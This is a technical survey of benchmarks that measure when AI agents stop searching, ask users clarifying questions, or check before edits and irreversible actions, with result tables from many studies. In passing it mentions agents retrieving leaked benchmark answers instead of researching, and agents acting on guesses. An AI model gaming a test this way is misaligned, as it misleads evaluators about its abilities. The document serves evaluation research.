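Prior knowledge changes how much evidence an agent needs. With the 85:15 jars, someone who starts at even odds needs two orange beads to become 97% sure of the orange jar, while someone with a sound reason to start at 90% reaches 98.1% after one. Likewise, an agent that is nearly sure of an answer from training may be right to confirm it with one search and stop.

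The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes *LiveBrowseComp*, a study by researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They tested models without tools and also ran a version of BrowseComp on a fixed collection of documents, from which they deleted every document that supported the right answer. The agents could search as usual but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. With four attempts allowed per question, six models averaged 26.1% without tools and 6.2% when searching with the supporting documents removed. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

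The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when the search found no support. But Shao and colleagues' ideal agent would decline to answer in this situation. The scores don't separate agents that switched to a wrong answer from agents that admitted they had found nothing, and admitting this is often better. The traces from the undamaged collection are stronger evidence of a problem, because when agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

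To remove the advantage of memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Checkers looked for older pages with the same information and discarded a question if they found substitutes for all its recent pages. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows average scores with search for five of the eleven models.

| Model | BrowseComp | Recent facts |
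|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

The drop ranged from 13.8 to 35.8 points across the eleven models. The new questions don't seem harder, since people using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp. Memory probably explains much of the drop. The claim that old rankings no longer predict new ones is weaker, because the rank correlation between the two sets was still 0.74. The correlation between two older sets, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, was 0.87, but with eleven models the difference between 0.74 and 0.87 could easily be due to chance.

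Agents also finished many BrowseComp questions in very few search rounds, but these short runs largely disappeared on the recent questions. An evaluator who saw only the BrowseComp runs might have called those agents hasty, even though many of them already knew the answer.

### Keeping memory out of the test

The simplest remedy is to remove questions that a model can answer without searching. Shao and colleagues dropped any question that an agent got right in one of three attempts without issuing a query. This fails to remove questions that an agent can answer from memory but searches once to confirm. A stricter filter is to test the model on each question several times without tools. This still removes only the questions it answers correctly. Questions for which the model confidently recalls a false answer stay in the test, and it may stop searching just as early on those.

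Filtering also has to remove every question that any model in the comparison can answer from memory. Filtering separately for each model would give the models different tests, and the model that can answer the most questions from memory would get the hardest one.

A sealed collection of documents lets the evaluator control what the agent can find, but the agent can still answer from memory. Fictional documents prevent this, because the agent cannot already know the birth year of an invented architect. But invented documents tend to be tidier than the web, with fewer copied pages and half-relevant results, and agents may recognise that they are being tested.

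Asking about recent facts lets agents search the real web, but the questions eventually stop being a fair test. A question that was safe in spring 2026 may be in the training data of a model released that winter. An agent with web access may also retrieve a benchmark's leaked answers instead of researching the question, as the University of Washington dissertation *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* mentions.

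Evaluators don't always need to eliminate memory. In ordinary use, a model's memory is legitimate evidence, and searching as though it had none would be wasteful. Evaluators can learn more by recording each model's success rate on every question without tools, then reporting its stopping behaviour separately for questions it could and couldn't answer from memory.

### WebDetective: which link was missing?

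*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, in which the evaluator knows the necessary facts beforehand. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions and a modified copy of Wikipedia. One question asks for the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. The copy omits the direct link to his father, so the agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. Each later name in the chain stays hidden until the agent visits the page before it.

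The question's wording gives no hint of this path. A HotpotQA-style version would ask for the husband of the stepmother of Kane's brother, so the agent would know what to look up and when it had finished. Without those hints, the agent has to decide whether it has enough evidence.

Song and colleagues check which pages the agent visited. For any missing link, they ask the model directly, for example who Kane's brother is, and count a right answer as knowledge it already had. An agent that takes an unexpected route also passes this check if a separate model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. The researchers then separately score whether the agent declined to answer when it lacked the necessary knowledge and whether it answered correctly when it had that knowledge. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise errors in either direction, so an agent that refuses every question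 doesn't earn a high refusal score.

| Model | Had enough knowledge | Correct answers | Refusal score | Evidence-use score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 9.4 | 49.4 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 37.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% | 6.6 | 24.2 |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 13.5% | 54.0 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 23.6 | 10.7 |

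GPT-5 failed on 49.5% of the questions but lacked the necessary knowledge on only 21%. It therefore had enough knowledge on at least 28.5% and still failed, so more searching was not the obvious remedy for most of its failures. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same share of correct answers, but Grok-4 was much better at recognising when it didn't have enough knowledge.

The last row shows a weakness in the method. GPT-OSS-120B answered 24% of the questions correctly but had "enough knowledge" for only 16%. It may have guessed, or memorized the final answer without the links. Song and colleagues excluded questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but they didn't repeat this check with the other models.

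The chain of family relationships can also fail to prove the answer. The husband of a brother's stepmother is usually one's father, but half-brothers can have different fathers. An agent that noticed this and refused to answer would lose points for being careful.

Some agents may also have used all 40 of their tool calls or filled their context windows, so evaluators who use this design should record how many calls each agent had left when it answered.

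### GSM-Agent: making the agent continue

For *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) took school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, separated each question from the facts needed to solve it, and wrote a fictional document around each fact. To answer a question about someone's total spending, an agent might have to find several receipts in a database of 32,315 documents. Each search returns five documents, and the agent can ask for further pages of results. Because the arithmetic is easy, most of the difficulty is in finding the facts and deciding when to stop searching.

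| Model | Tool calls | Found every document | Extra calls afterwards | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.3 | 53% | 4.9 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0 | 52% | 2.2 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 25% | 0.2 | 38% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.4 | 24% | 0.5 | 37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.1 | 17% | 0.3 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.9 | 8% | 0.0 | 19% |

This is one of the few designs that records both stopping too early and over-searching. An agent may have stopped too early if it answers before finding every relevant document, while calls made after it finds the last one suggest over-searching. The second measure is a little unfair because the agent can't know that there are no more relevant documents to find, so one more search to check is often sensible.

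Zhu and colleagues also report a "premature" rate, which counts answers that an agent attempted before its final decision. The rate is 0% for both o3 and DeepSeek-V3, but this doesn't mean that they always gathered enough evidence. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one tool call per problem. The share of runs that found every document is a much more useful measure.

For every model in the table, the number of problems answered correctly was higher than the number for which it had all the required documents. So either some of the "required" documents weren't necessary, or the models filled the gaps by guessing or from memory. They could have remembered some problems, because GSM8K has been public for years and the conversion kept many of the characters' names.

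Zhu and colleagues told Kimi-K2 and two Llama 4 models to keep searching whenever they tried to stop, and accuracy improved only marginally. Llama 4 Maverick gained little from further searches because it searched badly, even though its two tool calls per problem look like a clear case of stopping too early. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mainly to Gemini's fewer searches. But they didn't run this test on Gemini, and Kimi-K2 did no better than Gemini with nearly twice as many calls.

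### SeekerGym: does the agent know what it is missing?

In some tasks, the user wants everything relevant to a topic rather than a single answer. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats one document as the complete set of facts. The agent sees the introduction to a Wikipedia article or the abstract of a machine-learning survey, then writes queries to retrieve the rest. Each query returns every passage whose similarity in meaning to the query scores above a threshold. The test uses 120 articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys, averaging about 103.

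The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. The harness made a large difference. GPT-oss-20b found 42.5% when its context held each retrieved passage once, but 30.2% when it held the full history of queries and results, including repeats.

SeekerGym gives every agent the same number of queries rather than letting it decide when to stop. At various points, Kim and colleagues ask the model what fraction of the document it has seen. Four of the six models estimated this less accurately than if they had always guessed the average. All of them tended to overestimate when they had found almost nothing, and at that stage Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported that it was nearly finished.

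Kim and colleagues correct for this by measuring how far off each model's estimates were on documents where they knew the truth, then adding a margin wide enough to cover 90% of cases. GPT-oss-120b, the best estimator on the Wikipedia articles, needed a margin of 38 percentage points. The proposed stopping rule lets an agent stop only when its estimate minus the margin reaches the user's target. Even if GPT-oss-120b estimated that it had found everything, subtracting the margin would leave only 62%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it would leave 26%. The rule would therefore never let either agent stop if the user wanted 80% of the material.

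The passage count is based on a single article, so an agent gets no credit for relevant facts that the article omits. The similarity cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. For a query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12, the best passage scored 0.697. That was above the 0.65 cut-off Kim and colleagues chose, but with a cut-off of 0.70 the agent would have received nothing. And because the experiments didn't penalize extra searches, the main score can't be used to identify over-searching.

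### Choosing a method

The library agent that answered 1868 after one page shows how the methods differ.

| Method | Verdict on the library agent | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled traces | No fault, because the page was clear and seemed sufficient | The judge can be misled by the same page as the agent |
| Known required facts | It never found Collin or her birth year | The list may include facts the agent didn't need or omit another valid route |
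| Forced answers and forced continuation | Depends on whether its next searches would have reached the council's records | Memory, guessing and the choice of answering model affect the success rate |

Labelled traces suit real tasks, where nobody can list the necessary facts in advance. They show whether an answer had visible support in the trace, which is worth knowing even when the answer is right. Before relying on a model as judge, an evaluator should have people check a sample of its sufficiency labels and report agreement on those labels separately.

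Scoring against known facts is better for comparing models, because every agent faces the same requirements and the evaluator can see exactly what was missing. It doesn't show whether an agent could have found the missing fact with reasonable effort.

Forced answers best match the definition of stopping too early, because they estimate how much more evidence would have helped. Answers forced before any search also measure memory directly. But the result depends on which model answers. When Shao and colleagues gave the base agent's evidence to other agents, Search-R1's answers scored 3.50 points higher than the base agent's, while ASearcher's scored only 0.93 points higher. An evaluator should use the same answering model throughout and name it.

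The forced answer also needs an "I don't know" option, and the test needs some questions for which that is the right response. Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19 on a set of questions, half of which were unanswerable. On the answerable half, accuracy peaked at about seven searches and then levelled off. On the unanswerable half, which included questions about future events and questions with false premises, the model became steadily worse at declining to answer as the limit rose. A test with only answerable questions would not have shown that raising the limit to seven had a downside.

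A good way to start a new evaluation is with fictional documents whose facts are known. The evaluator can record which facts the agent had when it stopped, require an answer at that point, and then make it run several more searches. If the agent soon finds a missing fact, it probably stopped too early. If it never finds the fact, its queries are more likely the problem. If it already had every fact and still answered wrongly, more searching wouldn't have helped.

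## Testing whether an agent asks before it answers or acts

Sometimes an agent can get the evidence it needs only from the user. Suppose a user asks when the architect of the Harrow Lane Library was born, and two towns have a library with that name. An agent can read everything about both buildings and still not know which one the user means. It can ask, or it can give both architects' birth years, but if it picks one library and answers, it has stopped gathering evidence too early.

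### Removing a fact from a complete task

To test for this, an evaluator takes a task that agents can already solve and removes a fact needed to solve it, such as the name of the town. A simulated user, usually another language model, has the fact and provides it only if the agent asks. The evaluator then runs several versions of the task.

| Version | What a good agent does | What the version checks |
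|---|---|---|
| Complete, with a user to ask | Answers without asking | Needless questions |
| Fact missing, with a user to ask | Asks, then answers | Stopping too early |
| Fact missing, with nobody to ask | Reports that it can't tell | Whether the agent could guess or find the fact |

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if its reference models solved it at most 5% of the time with nobody to ask, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the facts restored.

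A missing fact doesn't always justify a question. If 90% of people who mention Harrow Lane mean the same town, asking raises the chance of a right answer by only 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of interrupting the user is less than a tenth of the value of a right answer. If the two towns are equally likely, asking raises the chance by 50 points. Few of the tests below specify how large the burden of an interruption is.

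### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns the board game Battleship into a game for a team of two. Four ships are hidden on a 64-tile grid. The Captain sees only the tiles revealed so far, and on each turn either fires at a tile or asks a question in ordinary language. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no, so the Captain can't simply ask where the ships are. Each game allows 40 shots and 15 questions.

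In the human comparison, 42 people played 126 games in pairs and took turns as Captain. They earned a bonus for each hit and lost part of it for each miss. Three language models then played Captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

Grand and colleagues rated each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty about the board. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A program first generates many boards that fit everything revealed so far. A model translates the question into a short piece of code that returns yes or no for any board, and running the code on all the boards gives p, the probability that the true answer is yes. Spotters make mistakes, so the calculation also assumes that an answer is wrong with probability ε. The gain is

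EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). The first term is the uncertainty about which answer the Captain will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from the Spotter's mistakes, which carries no information about the ships.

Suppose 100 boards are still possible and equally likely, 25 of them have a ship in row A, and the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time. If the Captain asks about row A, the chance of hearing yes is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. H(0.30) is 0.881 and H(0.10) is 0.469, so the Captain gains 0.412 bits. A question that splits the boards evenly yields 0.531 bits, the maximum for a yes-or-no question with this Spotter. The gain is zero if the Captain already knows the answer, which was true of 18.5% of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small open model.

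The Bayesian additions are programs that take over parts of the Captain's job:

- For better questions, the model proposes several and the program picks the one with the highest gain.
- For better shots, the program fires at the tile most likely to hold a ship, given all the answers so far.
- For better timing, the program compares the best chance of a hit now with the expected best chance after one more question, multiplied by 0.95, and asks only if the second is higher.

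The targeting score in the table combines the share of ship tiles the Captain hit with the share of shots that were hits.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 |
| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 0 | None |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 |
| – with better questions | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 |
| – with better shots | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 |
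| – with all three additions | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 |
| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 |
| – with all three additions | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 |
| – with better questions and shots | 0.722 | 7.2 | 0.499 |

Llama 4 Scout used nearly all its questions but still did far worse than a program that asked none and always fired at the tile most likely to be a hit. Its main weakness was in using the answers. Giving it better questions almost doubled the information it received but barely changed its score, while giving it better shots raised the score by 0.318. With both of these changes and a third, it beat people in about 82% of matched games and GPT-5 in 67%, at roughly 1% of GPT-5's cost.

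Grand and colleagues point out that people and GPT-5, the stronger players, asked fewer questions. Questions don't reduce the score, so leaving seven unused, as GPT-5 did, isn't necessarily a strength. When GPT-4o already had better questions and shots, adding the timing rule increased its questions from 11.6 to 15.0 and its score from 0.753 to 0.782. The rule also changed when GPT-4o asked, so the extra questions may not explain the whole gain. Making GPT-5 use all 15 questions would show whether it stops asking too early, but Grand and colleagues left it out of the timing experiment because of the cost.

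The additions also raised success rates in a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters, eight questions and one guess, from 30.0% to 72.4% for Llama 4 Scout and from 61.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o. Every player used all eight questions, so this game doesn't test whether an agent stops asking at the right time. Unlike most ambiguous requests from real users, both games have a known set of possibilities that a program can generate.

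### When the agent knows enough to answer

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a test from Harvard and Google DeepMind in which the evaluator knows exactly when the agent has enough information. It has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, k is the size of the smallest set of missing facts that would settle the answer in every case.

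For example, an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers always settles the matter, and no two of these facts always do, so k is 3. An agent that hears "yes" to gills can stop after one question, because only the shark has them. If the animal is a turtle, the agent needs all three answers. (The paper gives the penguin as the three-question case, but feathers alone identify it.)

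The right number of questions therefore depends on the replies the agent gets. Huang and colleagues score final sufficiency: whether the facts the agent collected leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. They use each problem with several different hidden answers, so guessing the most likely one doesn't work. This matters because in MediQ, an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model was right in 60 to 70% of cases before it asked anything.

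On the logic problems, models classified a problem with missing facts as complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they estimated the number correctly less than half the time, and when exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. The same models solved these problems once they had the facts, so the weakness was in gathering them.

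A poor first question did little harm if the agent kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, runs in which the first question found a needed fact and runs in which only the second did reached sufficiency at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. As more facts went missing, the correlation between a model's number of turns and its sufficiency rose from 0.19 to 0.66, although correlations across so few models are rough. Spreading the same number of questions over more turns often worked better than asking them together, because the agent could use each answer to choose the next question. On the easier mathematics problems, however, limiting models to one question per turn often led them to quit early and guess.

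The order of questions also mattered in the medical problems. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked questions out of order were less accurate, even when they eventually collected every fact.

Final sufficiency can't fall when an agent asks more than it needs to, so it detects only agents that ask too little. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all questions as equally burdensome. An evaluator who uses this design should also count the questions an agent asks after it has enough information.

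### Diagnosis with a price list

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when the agent requests it. A round of questions costs $300, the price of a physician visit, and each test has a price based on a US health system's list. The diagnostic conversations in *CaRT*, which are used partly to train models when to stop asking, don't put prices on evidence.

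| Who diagnosed | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a harness in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, o3 on its own settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser, which he had, and confirmed it with a test, spending $795 in total. So high spending on tests doesn't show that an agent stayed open to other diagnoses.

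The physicians' 19.9% is a poor guide to ordinary practice. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists, and they had to work without search engines or other outside help. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the models' figures cover all 304.

The prices make it possible to calculate the cost of extra accuracy, which most benchmarks don't allow. Moving from the $2,396 version of MAI-DxO to the $7,184 version adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, at a cost of about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. The cheaper version stops too early only if a correct diagnosis is worth more than that, and the benchmark doesn't set a value. It also contains no healthy patients, so it can't show whether an agent would keep testing someone who has nothing wrong.

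### Coding, driving and searching with missing details

Three benchmarks from 2026 remove details from longer tasks. HiL-Bench (Elfeki and colleagues) covers coding and database queries. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André) simulates a voice assistant in a car. DiscoBench, introduced in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues), is a set of mainly Chinese web-search questions. The models tested on CAR-bench included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, according to Promptfoo's *Agent Missing-Tool Hallucination*.

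| | HiL-Bench | CAR-bench | DiscoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300, with 1,131 gaps | 240, of which 50 are ambiguous | 211, with 463 ambiguities |
| Models | Four, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Several, including GPT-5 | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Main result | At best, 39.3% of database tasks and 9.4% of coding tasks solved | No model solved over half the ambiguous tasks in all three attempts | At best, 43.1% of questions answered correctly, or 53.1% when the prompt warned of possible ambiguity |
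| Needless questions | Lower the question score | Fail the task | Lower the detection score |

In a typical HiL-Bench task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what counts as quick. Other gaps in the tasks are contradictions, or instructions with several reasonable readings. The agent can discover most gaps only after it starts working. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A test that allows questions only at the start would miss most of these gaps.

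| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Gaps resolved | Coding: all facts given | Coding: must ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

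The success rates count a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. The paper's text gives slightly different best results, 38% and 12%. These rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps resolved is a better measure of asking, but it is also low.

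To penalise excessive questions, Elfeki and colleagues use Ask-F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of questions that were relevant and R is the share of gaps resolved. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5%. But every task has at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't detect an agent that always asks a few questions, even when it needs none.

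CAR-bench handles this better. If a user wants to drive to Paris and there are several routes, the agent should first check the user's stored preferences. It fails if it asks which route to take when the preferences show that the user always takes the fastest one, or if it chooses a route without asking when they show no such preference.

The conference's summary of *CAR-bench* reports a pass rate below 50% on the ambiguous tasks and attributes it to premature actions. In the full paper, this is the rate of passing all three attempts. GPT-5 passed 36% of these tasks every time and 68% at least once, so it passed 32% inconsistently and never passed the other 32%. The inconsistent results show that the decision to act or ask was partly random, much like the noisy choices in the beads task. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on the 36% is about 13 points either way. The pass rate also counts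 both acting too soon and asking needlessly as failures, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

In DiscoBench, one question refers to a game that "won an award" and was made by the company Pathea. Two of Pathea's games did, and the rest of the question depends on which one the user means. An agent that picks the wrong game can continue through every later step without meeting an obvious contradiction. Tao and colleagues grouped what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached.

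| What the agent did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Answered after at most three searches, without asking | 56.5% |
| Answered after more than three searches, without asking | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched longer than when they guessed quickly. The searching itself may not have caused this, because agents chose how long to search and probably searched longest at the hardest points. Still, the result suggests that searching was a poor substitute for asking. For a fairer comparison, the harness could return an agent to the same point several times and make it guess, search or ask.

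A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the warning, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. Models that asked more often did not always ask more relevant questions. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, and 94.7% of them addressed the real ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, but only 78.6% of them did.

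### How simulated users distort the results

A simulated user can give away information that a real one wouldn't. In early trials, Nori and colleagues' gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the agent requested a test whose result wasn't in the case file. The agent could infer from this that it was on the wrong track, since the published case would normally include the tests that mattered. The gatekeeper now invents a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic but concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

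HiL-Bench still has a version of this problem. Its simulated human replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a listed gap, which lets the agent infer that it can safely guess. The benchmark also lowers an agent's score for asking a sensible question that the designers didn't think of.

Simulated users are often too helpful as well. One DiscoBench question mentions a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that doesn't exist. When the agent asks about it, the simulated user immediately remembers that the nickname was "Land of Windmills", meaning the Netherlands. Real users may not remember, or may not notice their mistake, so the 93.4% success rate after asking probably overstates how often agents would succeed after asking real users.

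Other simulated users give wrong answers. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models as Spotters on 931 questions from the human games. The models' accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 92.8%, compared with 92.5% for people. GPT-4o got 72.8% of simple questions right but only 60.4% of those that depended on earlier moves or conversation. According to the formula for information gain, the best possible question gains 1 bit from a perfect Spotter, 0.531 bits from one who is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.189 bits from one who is wrong 25% of the time, so an agent that soon stops questioning an unreliable user may be making the right choice.

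The risk is greater when the same model simulates the user and judges the agent. In DiscoBench, Gemini 3 Flash simulates the user and scores each step. If it misinterprets a good question, it can withhold the clue and then mark the question as wrong. CAR-bench's simulated user also judges the agent in some tasks. Such errors are easier to find when a separate judge scores the agent and people check a sample of its decisions.

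Huang and colleagues avoid most of these problems in their mathematics, logic and gene tasks, where the agent picks a fact from a list and a program looks up its value. However, the agent never has to put a question into words. When a test needs ordinary language, an evaluator can first check the simulated user on questions with known answers, then vary how much the user knows. For the Harrow Lane question, one user could name the town when asked and another could have forgotten it. A good agent would ask each user once, then give the first user one birth year and the second user both years, labelled by town.

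## Testing whether an agent checks before an edit or an irreversible action

An agent needs stronger evidence before acting than before answering a question, because a mistaken action can do far more harm than a successful one does good. For example, an agent can easily correct a wrong birth year in its next message, but it may be unable to recover a deleted database.

### How sure an agent should be

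Suppose an action gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the action is right, its average result is pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when

p > L / (L + G).

If the gain from a correct action equals the loss from a wrong one, the threshold for acting is 50%. If the gain is 1 point and the loss is 99, the threshold is 99%. A lead of two beads from the 85:15 jars gives only a 97.0% chance of being right, so an agent that acted on it would lose about 2 points on average. The agent would need a lead of three, which gives 99.5%.

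Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a full disk is about to crash a server, leaving old files in place causes a loss D, and the threshold falls to (L − D)/(L + G). With D = 10, the threshold is 89%.

The agent can often do better by running a quick check than by either acting immediately or holding back. Say a user asks it to delete a folder of old build files, and it is 97% sure that the folder contains nothing else. Listing the contents carries a penalty of 0.01, and we assume for now that it always reveals a problem if there is one.

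| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Delete without looking | 0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2.00 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 |
| List the contents, then delete only if safe | 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96 |

An agent can be sure enough to act and still do better by checking first. If it is 99.5% sure, it scores 0.50 on average by deleting at once and 0.985 by looking first. It should skip the check only when (1 − p)L, the average loss that the check prevents, is smaller than the penalty for checking. In this example, it would have to be more than 99.99% sure. If it could restore the files at a loss of only 1, it could skip the check at 99%.

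Real checks miss problems. For example, a list of file names may not show that somebody still needs one of the files. If the listing misses a tenth of problems and never raises a false alarm, a clean result raises the agent's confidence that deleting the folder is safe from 97% to 99.7%, which is enough to delete it. If the listing misses half of them, a clean result raises confidence to only 98.5%, which is not enough. Unless another check can follow, the agent should then leave the folder alone whatever the listing shows, which makes the listing useless.

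### Deciding whether to edit documentation

Software documentation is a milder case, because a maintainer can reject a bad edit before readers see it. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests seven agents on 292 items from open source projects. Each item has a copy of the project's files and either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The agent has to return an edit or leave the documentation alone, which is the right response for 87 of the items.

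| Agent's model | Needless edits (of 87) | Missed edits (of 205) | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 11 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 23 | 32 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | 8 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 43 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38 | 23 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64 | 9 | 73 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost the same number of wrong decisions, but Sol's were mostly needless edits and Opus's were mostly missed edits. The models seem to differ more in how readily they edit than in how well they distinguish items that need an edit from items that don't.

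The benchmark favors agents that edit readily because it has a larger share of changes that need documentation than routine work does. Liu, Silva and colleagues estimate that about six routine code changes need no documentation for every one that does. If the error rates carried over to 700 such changes, Sol would make about 324 needless edits and miss 4 necessary ones, while Opus would make 90 and miss 21. Sol would be the better choice only if a missed update did more harm than about 14 needless edits. These figures are rough, partly because some "no edit" labels are based only on nobody having updated the documentation within 90 days, and somebody may have forgotten to.

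Needless edits often began with a misleading cue, such as an internal name that sounded like a feature for users. Once an agent had decided to edit, it tended to look for somewhere to put the text without reconsidering whether the text was needed. Missed edits sometimes came from a search that found nothing. The agent concluded that the project had left the feature out on purpose, but the search was just as likely to find nothing if the page was missing, so the empty result wasn't evidence for either explanation.

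The best overall score on the 117 items kept for the main comparison was 47.3 out of 100, so most edits also had faults. To find out why, Liu, Silva and colleagues audited 1,267 patches (proposed edits) from an earlier set of runs. They labelled the problems in each patch, then used the agent's trace to assign each serious problem one or more causes. In 33.1% of patches, the agent had stopped before it reached the decisive code, test or specification and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it had stopped at the first suitable page and missed others that the change affected. A patch can have both causes, so the two percentages can't be added together.

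Poor use of evidence was nearly as common. In 27.5% of patches, the agent had opened the relevant material but left parts of it out, and in 26.3% it had misread partial evidence or drawn too broad a conclusion from it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of the deployment tool Helm uses a new method by default for installing and upgrading. That is true of new installations, but installations created with version 3 keep the old method. The same patch explained this correctly further down, so the agent didn't need another search.

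The labels are also prone to hindsight bias, because anyone who knows that a patch is wrong can usually find a file the agent should have opened. Hardly any patches were free of serious defects, so there were too few successful runs to tell whether they stopped just as early. The paper gives no figure for how well labellers agreed on the causes. The lead author, Frances Liu, and one other author work for Promptless, which sells documentation agents and has an interest in showing that general-purpose ones fall short.

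### Two deleted databases

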